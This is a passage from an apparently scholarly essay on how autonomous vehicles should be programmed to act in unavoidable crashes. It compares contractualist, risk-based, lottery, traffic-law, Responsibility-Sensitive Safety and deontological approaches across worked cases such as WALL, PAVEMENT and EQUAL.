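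Derek Parfit proposed giving up the individualist restriction, which he blamed for the theory's trouble accounting for the number of people affected. James suspects that the fault lies instead with the greater burden principle, because under it every forgone benefit counts as a complaint, whatever the context. Scanlon now accepts that his formulation has serious problems and considers Parfit's challenge to that principle unresolved.

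The tie-breaking argument works better in WALL than leximin did, because Scanlon can treat 0.94 and 0.98 as a tie. However, he has no formula for how close two complaints must be to count as tied. If each of eight pedestrians stood to lose 0.6 and the passenger 0.98, it would be unclear whether the number of pedestrians should matter. An engineer would have to choose a cutoff, as with the rounding that could fix leximin.

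In PAVEMENT, each cyclist stands to lose 0.8 and the bystander 0.7. These losses are also close, so the two cyclists would win a tie-break and the vehicle would turn towards the bystander. But a complaint need not be about survival. Endörfer cites Rahul Kumar's distinction between objecting to what a permission would lead to and objecting to the permission itself. The bystander could object to any rule that lets vehicles steer at people who are clear of the traffic. If this objection strengthens the bystander's complaint enough, there is no tie to break and the number of cyclists no longer matters.

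In EQUAL, the two people have equally strong complaints, and there is no third person to break the tie. Braking, swerving and tossing a coin may all be acceptable. Scanlon allows for this, since facts about reasons may not be fully determinate, and so some moral questions may have no definite answer.

### Complaints before and after the crash

These comparisons used the odds at the moment of the emergency, but a manufacturer chooses the rule years earlier. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* describes a current debate about the point in time from which people should make their objections. On the ex ante view, a person objects to a risk, so the objection is weaker if the harm is unlikely. On the ex post view, whoever ends up injured objects to the whole injury, however unlikely it was.

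Endörfer illustrates the difference with falling aeroplane parts. In the example, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million lifetime chance of being badly hurt by a falling part. Ex ante, nobody can reject air travel, because this risk is a smaller burden than going without flights. Ex post, about ten people will be badly hurt, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a traveller who would have to stay at home.

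James defends the ex ante view. He points out that one driver's risk of killing someone on a trip to the shops may be too small for the driver to consider, but a regulator who can see thousands of trips may have to act on it. The maker of an autonomous fleet is in much the same position as the regulator, because it can foresee the pattern even if each journey is very safe.

We can apply the ex ante view to an imaginary city of a million people, with ten crashes like WALL and ten like PAVEMENT over a lifetime. Half the residents always travel in autonomous vehicles and half never do. One in five residents rides a bicycle, and everybody is equally likely to be the bystander. The table gives a person's lifetime risk of dying in each kind of crash, in chances per million.

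| Case | Person | If vehicles brake | If vehicles swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL | Always rides | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| WALL | Never rides | 76 | 0.8 |
| PAVEMENT | Cycles | 80 | 7 |
| PAVEMENT | Never cycles | 0 | 7 |

In WALL, a non-rider's complaint against braking is about 75 in a million, compared with about 20 in a million for a rider's complaint against swerving. The vehicles should therefore swerve, and this conclusion doesn't require adding different people's complaints together. Larger groups still have an advantage, because a person is more likely to be in one. James credits Sophia Reibetanz with showing how expected harms can account for the number of people affected in this way.

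However, the result depends on how many people share each risk. If only a tenth of the residents rode and the same ten crashes occurred, each rider would have a complaint of 98 in a million against swerving, and each non-rider would have a complaint of about 42 in a million against braking. The vehicles should then brake, although braking would still kill 38 people instead of 10.

In PAVEMENT, a cyclist's complaint against braking is 73 in a million, and a non-cyclist's complaint against swerving is 7 in a million. If only survival mattered, the vehicles should swerve toward the bystander. James offers a way to resist this conclusion. He considers a lottery that saves millions of lives by forcing people into medical experiments, and argues that the issue is how much weight to give people's interest in controlling their own bodies, however small their risk of being selected. A bystander could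 appeal to a similar interest, as could someone who rejects Harris's survival lottery.

The ex ante view faces a further difficulty when a policy is applied to a particular person. Johann Frick, who also defends the view, holds that each stage of a policy must be justifiable to the people it affects at that stage. One stage in WALL is the moment when the vehicle steers a particular passenger towards the wall. At that stage, the tiny lifetime risks are irrelevant, the losses are again 0.98 and 0.94, and we need the tie-breaking argument after all.

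In a related problem from Reibetanz, an unexploded mine will injure one of a hundred workers, but nobody knows which. If we divide each worker's complaint by a hundred, a person who could save the victim by accepting a mild illness may seem free to refuse. James suggests treating this as an easy rescue, in which we should not discount the workers' claims. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting complaints only by objective risk, not by our ignorance. If the mine already lies under one worker's path, that worker's complaint may be close to full strength. This may change little for a fleet policy, since nothing yet settles who will be in a crash ten years from now. It could matter in the emergency itself, when a pedestrian's survival may depend on a settled fact, such as bone strength, that the vehicle can't detect.

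The ex post view makes the comparison in WALL simpler. Over ten such crashes, somebody dies under either rule, and every victim's complaint is about death, so the complaints are equally strong. The tie-breaking argument therefore favours swerving, whether riders are half the population or a tenth. Over ten crashes like PAVEMENT, braking kills about 16 cyclists and swerving kills about 7 bystanders. The complaints about death are again equally strong, and the answer depends on whether the bystander has a further objection.

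The usual criticism of the ex post view is that it forbids too much. As James argues, nothing people gain from an ordinary activity seems to outweigh a complaint about premature death, so any activity that will eventually kill someone looks impermissible. This is a serious problem when deciding whether to allow cars or aeroplanes, but less so when choosing between two crash rules, because people will die under both.

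Endörfer limits the ex post view to foreseeable harms. He proposes that harm is foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1/*n*, or, put another way, when it is almost certain that at least one person will be harmed. These are not quite the same. If the risks are independent and *n* is large, the chance of at least one victim is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.63

The flight-path example passes both tests, because when ten victims are expected, at least one is almost certain. Whether a crash rule passes may depend on the size of the fleet. If a PAVEMENT crash happened once in a billion kilometres, a fleet that drove 100 million kilometres would have about a 10% chance of one, and a fleet that drove ten billion would average ten. The smaller fleet's operator could therefore discount the bystander's complaint when the larger fleet's operator could not, even though their vehicles would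 behave identically.

Endörfer's main argument against the ex ante view, which he calls the callousness objection, is that it can't justify full compensation for victims. In one example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to falling debris. Kumar would permit air travel if airlines took due care and Jeb had a claim to compensation. But Endörfer argues that an ex ante contractualist can justify only compensation discounted by how unlikely the injury was. If an arm were worth a million dollars, a one-in-a-million risk would justify one dollar. Ex post contractualists can require full compensation, and Endörfer argues that this also makes their view less prohibitive than critics suppose.

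The objection is persuasive for injuries, but money can't compensate someone who is dead. The objection also doesn't help much in choosing between braking and swerving, because the manufacturer could owe compensation to whoever got hurt under either rule.

### Is there a level of risk that everyone must accept?

If small enough risks are acceptable, someone has to decide what counts as small. Scharding (2020), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that people with different attitudes to risk could reasonably reject any single threshold derived from the ex ante approach or from a related approach, mutual constraint. Scharding instead proposes calculating a population's average risk preference and permitting only thresholds below it.

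Suppose three people would accept yearly risks from autonomous vehicles of 1, 5 and 30 in a million. The average is 12 in a million, so the most cautious person might face nearly twelve times the risk they are willing to bear, mostly because one other person has an unusual tolerance for danger. Averaging also combines people's preferences, which is hard to reconcile with a test that considers complaints one at a time.

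A Scanlonian could reply that the threshold should not depend on individual temperament. A standpoint includes the reasons that people in a certain position normally have, and an unusual dread of cars may not be among them. But this reply does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to decide how much caution is normal.

Attitudes to risk can't settle WALL, at least for someone who cares only about surviving. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose work Scharding draws on, allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. If an option has a chance *p* of a better outcome and otherwise leads to a worse one, its value to a person is

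u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where *r* describes that person's attitude to risk. A neutral person has r(p) = p, and a cautious one might have r(p) = p². If death is worth 0 and survival is worth 1, the formula reduces to r(p), which rises as *p* rises. Cautious and reckless people will both prefer the rule that gives them the higher chance of survival.

People's attitudes to risk can matter once injuries are possible. Let full health be worth 1, survival with a broken leg 0.95, and death 0. One manoeuvre is certain to break your leg, and the other gives you a 0.96 chance of escaping unhurt and a 0.04 chance of dying. A risk-neutral person prefers the second, by 0.96 to 0.95. A cautious person who squares the chance of the better outcome values the second at only 0.96², or about 0.92, and so prefers the broken leg. Each could reject a rule that chose the manoeuvre the other prefers.

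### Giving everyone a ticket

In *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (2020), Scharding compares four algorithms for crashes in which someone must die: kill fewer people, protect passengers, show equal concern for survival, and recognize everyone's interests. Scharding defends the last, arguing that it would probably reduce the number of deaths without treating numbers as a sufficient reason to kill anyone.

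The argument starts from what Scharding calls the new trolley problem of explaining why it seems wrong to kill a smaller group merely because it is smaller. Scharding's answer is that doing so disrespects the humanity of the people in it. In WALL, the reasoning might be that the passenger's interest in living is as important as any pedestrian's, but a rule that always saves the larger group gives that interest no chance of prevailing, and the only justification to the passenger is that there are more people on the other side. On this reasoning, a respectful rule would give each person's interest some real influence on the outcome.

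An algorithm that only *probably* kills fewer people presumably involves chance, and the natural way to include it is Timmermann's lottery, which Scharding cites. The vehicle picks one person at random and takes the manoeuvre that is best for that person. Equal concern for survival could similarly mean Taurek's coin toss. On these readings, the expected deaths under the four algorithms are as follows.

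| Algorithm | WALL | PAVEMENT | EQUAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill fewer people | Swerves: 1.03 | Swerves: 0.7 | Tie: 0.7 |
| Protect passengers | Brakes: 3.81 | No answer | No answer |
| Equal concern for survival | Tosses a coin: 2.42 | Tosses a coin: 1.15 | Tosses a coin: 0.7 |
| Recognize everyone's interests | Swerves 4 times in 5: 1.59 | Swerves 2 times in 3: 1 | Swerves half the time: 0.7 |

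Compared with always swerving, the lottery in WALL raises the passenger's chance of survival from 0.01 to about 0.21 and lowers each pedestrian's from 0.99 to about 0.80, adding an average of 0.56 deaths per crash. The lottery also does well in the child and mother case, because neither ticket leads the vehicle to stay on course and kill both.

Whether the passenger needs this chance depends on what respect requires. On Scanlon's account, the passenger's claim already has influence because it cancels one pedestrian's claim. It loses only because the other pedestrians have claims too. Losing after a fair comparison is not obviously disrespectful, and a pedestrian who would die because the passenger won the lottery could ask why four lives should be lost out of respect for one person.

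The lottery is also hard to defend ex ante. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people has a 0.79 chance of survival if the vehicle always swerves but only 0.68 under the lottery, so before the crash that person has no reason to want the lottery. Its appeal depends on thinking about the particular passenger already in the vehicle.

In PAVEMENT, the lottery gives the bystander a one in three chance of being left alone, but two times in three it makes the vehicle turn onto the pavement. A bystander who thinks that vehicles should never steer at people there will not feel that this chance recognises their interest in not being steered at. The bystander objects that the lottery treats all claims to survive as equal when they are not.

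### People who bear the risk and get no ride

Like Jeb, someone who never rides in an autonomous vehicle bears a risk from other people's travel. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey considers roads shared by autonomous and human-driven vehicles, where wealthier people are the first to use the safer ones. He proposes that manufacturers distribute the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone who might be harmed, unless they have a morally compelling reason not to.

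Reducing total deaths and injuries is such a reason, and Berkey gives it priority over equality. He expects little conflict between the two because people rarely know which side of an emergency they will be on, so minimising harm tends to even out their risks beforehand. One exception is someone who always drives a certain road in the direction that makes them the more likely victim.

In one of Berkey's cases, a human-driven bus with 31 people aboard has swerved into the path of an autonomous car on a cliffside road. If the car keeps its course, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the edge and killing everyone aboard. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying. A rule that always protected the car's occupants would keep it on course. Any single bus passenger could reject that rule without appealing to the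 number of people aboard, since a 90% risk of death is a much greater burden than a 10% risk.

Another case shows how an autonomous vehicle can harm people without touching them. An autonomous SUV comes upon a stopped car with two people inside. It could hit a concrete wall, with a 2% risk of death and a 30% risk of serious injury to its occupant. It could also cross the oncoming lane, and its occupant would probably be unhurt. But an approaching truck might then swerve into the stopped car, and each person in that car would have about a 63% chance of dying. An SUV programmed to put its occupant first would cross the lane, and it might never appear in the crash statistics.

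Berkey considers the argument that people who switch to autonomous vehicles deserve extra protection because they make the roads safer. He would accept this if everyone could afford to switch. While access depends on wealth, he thinks riders can't demand a larger share of the benefit from people who can't afford to switch. He accepts that cheap driverless rides might reduce this inequality. That would strengthen riders' claims against people who still chose to drive, but not against pedestrians, who don't pose a comparable danger to others.

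For the same reason, Berkey suggests that pedestrians and cyclists may be entitled to more than equal protection. People who choose to travel by car create serious risks for others and should perhaps bear more of them. This weakens the passenger's complaint in WALL, so the pedestrians may have the stronger claim regardless of their number. If the numbers were reversed, it might still be wrong to hit one pedestrian to save four passengers. This argument is of little help in PAVEMENT, where the people at risk are two cyclists and a person on foot.

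Under Scanlon's test, non-riders could object to vehicles that always favour their occupants even if, as a manufacturer might argue, those vehicles would make everyone safer than today. Suppose a non-rider's yearly risk of dying on the road is now 50 in a million. It would fall to 30 with occupant-first vehicles and to 15 with vehicles that share risk fairly. A rider's risk would be 5 with occupant-first vehicles and 10 with fair ones. In a bargain where the alternative is no autonomous vehicles, non-riders gain from either kind and may have to accept the occupant-first one. Scanlon's test also compares the two kinds with each other. Choosing the occupant-first rule over the fair one would add 15 in a million to a non-rider's risk, while the opposite choice would add only 5 in a million to a rider's, so non-riders have the stronger complaint.

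Berkey agrees that if the only choice were between occupant-first vehicles and the present roads, we should prefer the vehicles. He doubts that this is the only choice, because people who learn how safe autonomous vehicles are should be willing to buy fairer ones. Surveys in Britain and Japan give some reason to doubt this, since a mandated setting made people less willing to buy. But a buyer who wants to choose the setting may still prefer a fair vehicle to driving, and robotaxi passengers don't usually choose a ride based on its crash software.

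Manufacturers might also point out that they already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants and endanger people in smaller cars. Berkey finds that troubling too, and thinks relative safety on the road should not be for sale. In his view, the main obligation falls on whichever company might be first to sell autonomous vehicles that favour their occupants. Once one company has done so, he thinks its competitors are probably permitted to follow, because their restraint would no longer change how risk is distributed. Non-riders would then have a sound complaint that no single manufacturer could remedy, which is a good reason to bind all manufacturers to the rule.

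## Do simple traffic rules already contain the agreement?

The contract theories so far depend on what people would accept in some imagined situation, and most of them need estimates of each person's chance of survival. A vehicle could instead follow a few public rules that don't require those estimates. In one version of this approach, real road users are asked to consent to a new rule. According to another, the rule already exists in traffic law, which legislators and courts have been refining for a century.

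### Brake hard and never swerve

The simplest proposal, from Mihály Héder of the Hungarian research institute MTA SZTAKI, is that in an emergency the vehicle should brake hard and never swerve. As a contractarian, he thinks the industry should propose rules and ask for a compromise "rather than chasing for moral truths". Companies would publicise the rule, perhaps even advertise it, and apply it as consistently as possible.

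Héder expects people to compromise more easily here than on other social questions because they change roles. Someone may walk in the morning, cycle during the day and take an autonomous cab in the evening. But changing roles doesn't favour braking in particular. By Harsanyi's formula, a person with an equal chance of being any of the five people in WALL would want the vehicle to swerve. The case for braking therefore depends on Héder's other reasons, which concern the information vehicles have and how people respond to the vehicles.

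A vehicle's detections are always uncertain, and it can only partly measure that uncertainty. If people know that a car will sacrifice its passengers to save a group, a malicious person could kill the passengers by jumping in front of it or by making its software detect pedestrians who aren't there. Even without malice, a pedestrian might leap in the direction the car swerves. Héder reports that people who want cars to sacrifice one person to save many often backtrack when they hear such scenarios. Someone could also step out in front of a car that always brakes to make it stop, but that would usually delay the passengers rather than kill them.

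Héder accepts that in present traffic his rule would cause some deaths that a human driver might have prevented. He hopes that these emergencies will stop arising as people adapt to predictable vehicles. To save lives overall, his rule would have to make crashes like WALL at least 73% rarer than a swerving rule would, and crashes like PAVEMENT at least 56% rarer. He gives no evidence of such a large effect, and people who stumble into the road from behind a parked car are probably not considering how an approaching vehicle will behave.

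The evidence that predictability matters is better for ordinary traffic. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, cite Noah Goodall's finding that other vehicles rear-end automated vehicles at 4.8 times the rate for human-driven ones. Goodall thought a likely reason was where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions. This supports predictable behaviour, but it is also a warning about braking. The rule "brake hard" is easy to understand, but the driver behind may not see why the car is stopping.

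### How much would a swerve achieve?

Hölzer argues more cautiously that vehicles should brake by default until they can manage the uncertainty of swerving. The German act requires vehicles to reduce harm, but he argues that this requirement justifies a swerve only if the vehicle can foresee the result well enough. A swerving vehicle may encounter people it hasn't detected, or people who react unpredictably. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. He adds that most real dilemmas would begin with someone's unlawful behaviour, and he finds it questionable to weigh that person's life against the lives of people who obeyed the law. Surveys show some support for inaction, and the philosopher Rob Lawlor has also argued against swerving.

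Uncertainty about what is in the next lane is a reason for caution about swerving, but not for a complete ban. Suppose a pedestrian ahead has a 0.7 chance of dying if the vehicle brakes, and the next lane looks empty. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the lane contains an undetected motorcyclist, who would also have a 0.7 chance of dying, swerving leads to 0.035 expected deaths. Even a fairly unreliable vehicle should swerve here. Hölzer's default allows this, and so would a stay-in-lane rule under which the vehicle brakes as hard as possible and does not swerve towards anyone else. Héder's rule does not allow it.

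In towns, however, swerving may add little. Suppose a car has to move 2 metres sideways to miss someone and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². This takes

√(2 × 2 / 5) ≈ 0.9 seconds

At 50 km/h, the car travels about 12.4 metres while swerving, slightly more than the 12.1 metres it needs to stop at 8 m/s². At 100 km/h, it travels about 25 metres but needs 48 metres to stop. Swerving therefore helps mainly on fast roads, where losing control is also more dangerous.

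*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into a vehicle's path, also supports braking. Braking at up to 8 m/s² could prevent every collision unless the hazard was only half a second away, and even then it failed in 22% of the samples in one set and 28% in the other. In half a second, the car in the example above could move only about 0.6 metres sideways.

Software doesn't always brake hard, though. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of the Autoware driving software. In one part of the tests, Autoware reacted within 1.5 seconds in 82 of 102 runs, but in most collisions it then braked at 0.5 m/s² or less, whatever the situation required. At 0.5 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 193 metres to stop.

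### The duty of care as a social contract

Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, worked with engineers at Ford on the view that the contract already exists. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the traffic code, court decisions and the wider law form a social contract for driving. Its core is the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure other road users. They set out four principles for the driving system:

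- Principle 0: The system must "maintain a strict duty of care to each road user". It may not breach its duty to one person "to resolve a conflict with another".
- Principle 1: The system must set aside particular traffic rules when (a) this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, (b) no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, (c) the system predicts that "a greater harm would occur by following the code", and (d) the manoeuvre breaches no duty of care to another road user.
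- Principle 2A: Where traffic rules are explicit, the system must comply with them unless this conflicts with principle 1.
- Principle 2B: Where the rules call for interpretation or judgement, the system must plan manoeuvres that improve its own or other people's mobility, if these "do not present an unreasonable risk".

Principle 1 is based on the necessity defence, which excuses breaking the law when there is no other reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A Texas court held that drivers may leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. California's jury instructions treat swerving as part of ordinary care when it is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. A human driver in California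 who followed Héder's rule might therefore be negligent.

D'Amato and colleagues consider a pedestrian who suddenly enters a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for the vehicle to stop. If the oncoming lane is empty, the vehicle crosses the line and then returns to its lane. If a car is coming, the vehicle stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, although it will hit the pedestrian. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes describes this as resolving the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. He thinks people who follow the rules would then have nothing to fear from autonomous vehicles.

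To put the principles into software, D'Amato and colleagues define three zones around the vehicle. The outermost is for passengers' comfort. Inside it is the duty-of-care zone, the smallest distance from others that reasonable care allows, which varies with speed, weather and the type of road user. The innermost is the collision zone, the vehicle's outline plus a margin for sensor error. The vehicle may not deliberately bring another person or object into the duty-of-care zone. Following this rule requires predicting where people will be, but does not require estimating how many would die in a crash.

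### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) also starts from the duty of care. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way, and should take care where visibility is limited. The fifth rule is to avoid an accident whenever this is possible without causing another.

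For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at its maximum rate, *B*, while the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*. The distance is safe if the rear car can still stop in time.

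Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests starting values of 1 second for ρ, 3.5 m/s² for *a*, 4 m/s² for *b* and 8 m/s² for *B*. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the distance is

13.9 + 1.75 + 37.8 − 12.1 ≈ 41 metres

The usual rule in Germany is to leave a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, which is 25 metres at 50 km/h. More pessimistic assumptions make following safer but slow the traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. An actual agreement could be useful here, because everyone can understand a choice between longer gaps and faster traffic.

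Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions would occur if all road users followed the rules and the model's assumptions held. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later verified the distance rules formally. In real traffic, a vehicle that follows the rules can still crash because of someone else's mistake, but under the model it is not responsible. Intel also says that nobody can blame such a vehicle for causing the collision.

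RSS doesn't settle dilemmas because it is designed to avoid blame, not to choose between victims. If someone else behaves improperly, the vehicle must take evasive action, provided this doesn't violate its duties to others. If no such manoeuvre exists, it has only its ordinary response, usually braking, and the model doesn't compare the people the vehicle might hit. According to Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, the company's software library for RSS doesn't yet include evasive manoeuvres.

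The table compares what each approach would do in the main cases.

| Situation | Héder's rule | Duty-of-care principles | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person ahead, next lane empty | Brakes | Swerves if braking is not enough | Swerves if braking is not enough |
| WALL, PAVEMENT and EQUAL | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Child and mother | Brakes and kills both | May steer, but no direction given | Brakes and kills both |

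In WALL, the duty-of-care principles require braking because the vehicle may not deliberately steer at an object either. In the case of the child and mother, the principles allow steering because it involves nobody new. This gives them an advantage over the other two approaches, though they would still need a coin toss or some other way to pick a side.

### When nobody is to blame

Gerdes holds that the person who created a conflict should bear the risk and that the vehicle should not draw anyone new into the conflict. These two ideas usually lead to the same manoeuvre, but they can differ after a mechanical failure. Suppose an autonomous car's brakes fail as it approaches people who are lawfully using a crossing, and it can miss them only by steering into a wall. The car created this conflict, so the first idea suggests that the risk should stay with the car. But the published requirements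 forbid steering into the wall and classify the pedestrians as the "imminent hazard".

The passenger is innocent too, so fault doesn't settle the matter. Negligence law doesn't either. D'Amato and colleagues cite a Florida decision under which a mechanical failure can rebut the presumption that the rear driver in a collision was negligent. That helps a court decide who must pay, but it doesn't help an engineer decide where the car should steer. RSS can't help either, because it assumes that the hardware works, and Héder's rule gives no guidance if the car can't brake.

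The principles work better for natural hazards. If a tree falls in front of the vehicle and a car is approaching in the next lane, the vehicle brakes and hits the tree. Its passenger's bad luck doesn't seem a good enough reason to pass the danger to the people in the other car.

Under RSS, a vehicle may assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly enter its path. If a child runs out from behind a parked car and the vehicle responds properly, the vehicle is not responsible for the collision. Gerdes's account would similarly treat the child as having created the conflict, but a four-year-old has not broken an agreement in any sense that would make the child's death fair. The vehicle may still be right not to swerve into an oncoming car, but the justification has to come from the claims of the people in that car, not from the child's conduct.

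More depends on what the vehicle assumes beforehand. Suppose it must be able to stop for a child who appears 6 metres ahead, with a 0.2-second delay before it brakes at 8 m/s². Its highest safe speed, *v*, satisfies

0.2v + v² / 16 = 6

which gives about 8.3 metres per second, or 30 km/h. If it may assume that no child will run out, it can drive faster. A parent who was negotiating the rules would probably care more about this assumption than about whether the car swerves.

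### Unequal harms

D'Amato and colleagues simplify the necessity defence by counting any collision as a harm "independent of severity". Suppose, in their example with an oncoming car, that staying in the lane gives the pedestrian a 0.7 chance of dying, while swerving would cause a glancing blow that gives the other driver a 0.01 chance. Under their rule, the vehicle must still hit the pedestrian. This holds even if swerving would only bring it too close to the other car, because it may not bring anyone new into the duty-of-care zone. D'Amato and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that an overly large zone could remove useful ways to escape.

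Under Scanlon's greater burden principle, the pedestrian could reasonably reject this rule. The other driver can reply that they followed the rules and relied on others to do the same. That reply is strong if the driver might otherwise be killed, but weak if the likely result is a dented door. The principles would be easier to justify if they allowed a vehicle to impose a small risk on someone not already in danger to prevent a very large risk to someone else.

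A large difference in the number of people at risk is also a problem. With forty pedestrians in WALL, the vehicle would brake under all three approaches, just as it would under maximin. D'Amato and colleagues admit that their principles don't guarantee the best outcome. Gerdes adds that a company whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability, because nothing in the social contract justifies that choice.

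The legal sources are less clear than this suggests. Florida's version of the necessity defence requires the harm avoided to outweigh the harm caused, so a jury has to compare the two. D'Amato and colleagues observe that no traffic law or appeal decision requires a driver to consider a crash's overall effect on society, but that doesn't mean the law forbids it. They derive the ban on trading one person's safety for other people's from their own "strict interpretation" of the duty of care, which they support with a philosophical argument that rights take priority over utility. One could accept that traffic law is the social contract and still think it permits a swerve to save forty people.

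### When may a vehicle break the rules?

Reed and colleagues examine two apparently simple traffic rules: keep to the speed limit and stay off the pavement. They draw on responses to a consultation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, and on informal discussions with experts. British law already makes an exception to the second rule for drivers who leave the road to save a life or respond to a similar emergency.

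Most respondents thought an automated vehicle could mount the kerb to avoid a collision, but only as a last resort and with care for anyone on the pavement. A minority would never allow it. Many objected to doing it at speed, since the impact could burst a tyre or make the vehicle lose control. About a third would allow a vehicle to mount the kerb simply to keep traffic moving. Some would never let a vehicle break the speed limit, while others would allow it for 5 or 10 seconds at most, perhaps to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived.

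Reed and colleagues think breaking a rule can be justified when it carries less overall risk than obeying it. They don't think anyone could list all the exceptions in advance, or that a vehicle could learn the right values from examples of driving. They therefore want governments to consult the public and define "ethical goal functions", mathematical measures of how good or bad different kinds of behaviour and outcome are. But a goal function needs the weights and risk estimates that simple rules were meant to avoid. With some weights, it could also send the vehicle onto the pavement in PAVEMENT.

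*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), based on interviews with experts, takes a middle position, putting safety first but allowing limited, justified departures from the law when strict compliance would undermine important values. D'Amato and colleagues are stricter. They say that unless a collision is imminent, a company that thinks a clear rule is pointless should ask the regulator to change it.

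These disagreements weaken the claim that the law already contains the answer. An emergency exception lets a driver use judgement and a court assess it afterwards. The exception can be a good law even if people disagree about when it applies, but an engineer has to decide in advance when the car should use it.

### Who agreed to the traffic code?

Héder describes the arrival of the car as a bargain in which pedestrians gave up part of the street in exchange for traffic lights. They probably could not have refused. If motorists had more influence when governments divided up the road, a rule that follows existing law preserves their advantage. Someone who crosses between junctions "creates" a conflict partly because the law has given that space to vehicles.

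D'Amato and colleagues appeal to a version of social contract theory in which people's only ethical requirement is to fulfill their legal duties. Rawls and Scanlon instead use agreement to judge whether laws are fair. A rule that has been in force for a century may still be one that people wouldn't accept from behind a veil of ignorance, or that pedestrians could reasonably reject.

It is also unclear which agreement people have made. Reed and colleagues note that human drivers regularly break traffic rules in small ways without punishment, whereas an autonomous vehicle records every breach. If the social contract is what people tolerate, it may include some speeding. Gerdes rejects this because such driving has no legal basis. American traffic law also varies by state, and few traffic cases reach an appeals court, so many legal questions remain unsettled.

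Héder's proposal avoids some of these difficulties because he would ask people for consent again, though this matters only if they can refuse. D'Amato and colleagues reply more practically that if autonomous vehicles reliably obey the traffic code, legislators can change how the vehicles behave by changing the code. For example, legislators could give pedestrians priority on every residential street. A person who stepped into the road there would no longer be the one creating the conflict, and vehicles would have to drive slowly enough to give way.

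## How do deontological designs differ from agreed rules?

Suppose a legislature withdrew the traffic code's protection for pedestrians by passing a popular law that let vehicles drive onto the pavement whenever this would save more lives. If crash rules get their authority from agreement, the bystander in PAVEMENT might then have little basis for complaint. On a deontological view, steering a vehicle at the bystander would still wrong them. Their right not to be killed doesn't come from an agreement, so other people can't remove it by agreeing to a new law.

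Deontological designs constrain what a vehicle may do to a person, even when violating a constraint would reduce total harm. These constraints protect rights that people can usually waive, but only on their own behalf. A passenger could ask the car to sacrifice them for a group of pedestrians, but not to sacrifice a pedestrian for them. Consent therefore still matters, but it must be the actual consent of the person at risk, which a vehicle can't obtain in the last half-second before a crash. Designers have to decide beforehand which rights people have, and they disagree about this almost as much as contract theorists disagree about what people would accept.

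### Involved and uninvolved people

In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White argue that a vehicle should minimise harm among people already involved in an impending crash, but should never draw in anyone uninvolved. They give two accounts of what "uninvolved" means and don't choose between them.

The rights reading comes from Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem in 1967. Foot compared two doctors. The first gives a scarce drug to five patients instead of to one who needs the whole supply, and the second kills one patient to give his organs to five others. Only the second doctor's act seems wrong. Foot explained this by arguing that negative rights not to be harmed are stronger than positive rights to be helped. The patients who need the drug have only positive rights to it, so the first doctor may save the larger number, but taking the organs would violate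 a negative right. On the road, the people who are uninvolved in this sense are those who would be unharmed if the vehicle took no action.

The claims reading comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her 1976 example, a runaway trolley is heading for five railway workers who know the track is dangerous and earn extra for working there. The mayor could turn it onto a side track, but he has invited a picnicker there and promised him that the spot is safe. Thomson argued that the mayor should not turn the trolley, because the picnicker has a stronger claim against him than the workers have. On this reading, people are uninvolved if they can legitimately expect to be safe where they are and haven't chosen to take part in traffic.

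Both readings protect the bystander in PAVEMENT, but they differ in WALL and EQUAL. In WALL, the passenger will almost certainly survive if the vehicle brakes, so on the rights reading the passenger is uninvolved and the vehicle must brake. On the claims reading, all five people are involved, because the passenger chose to travel by car and benefits from it, and the pedestrians have entered the road. The vehicle therefore minimises harm by swerving into the wall. In EQUAL, the rights reading protects the person in the next lane, while the claims reading treats both people as part of the traffic and leaves a tie.

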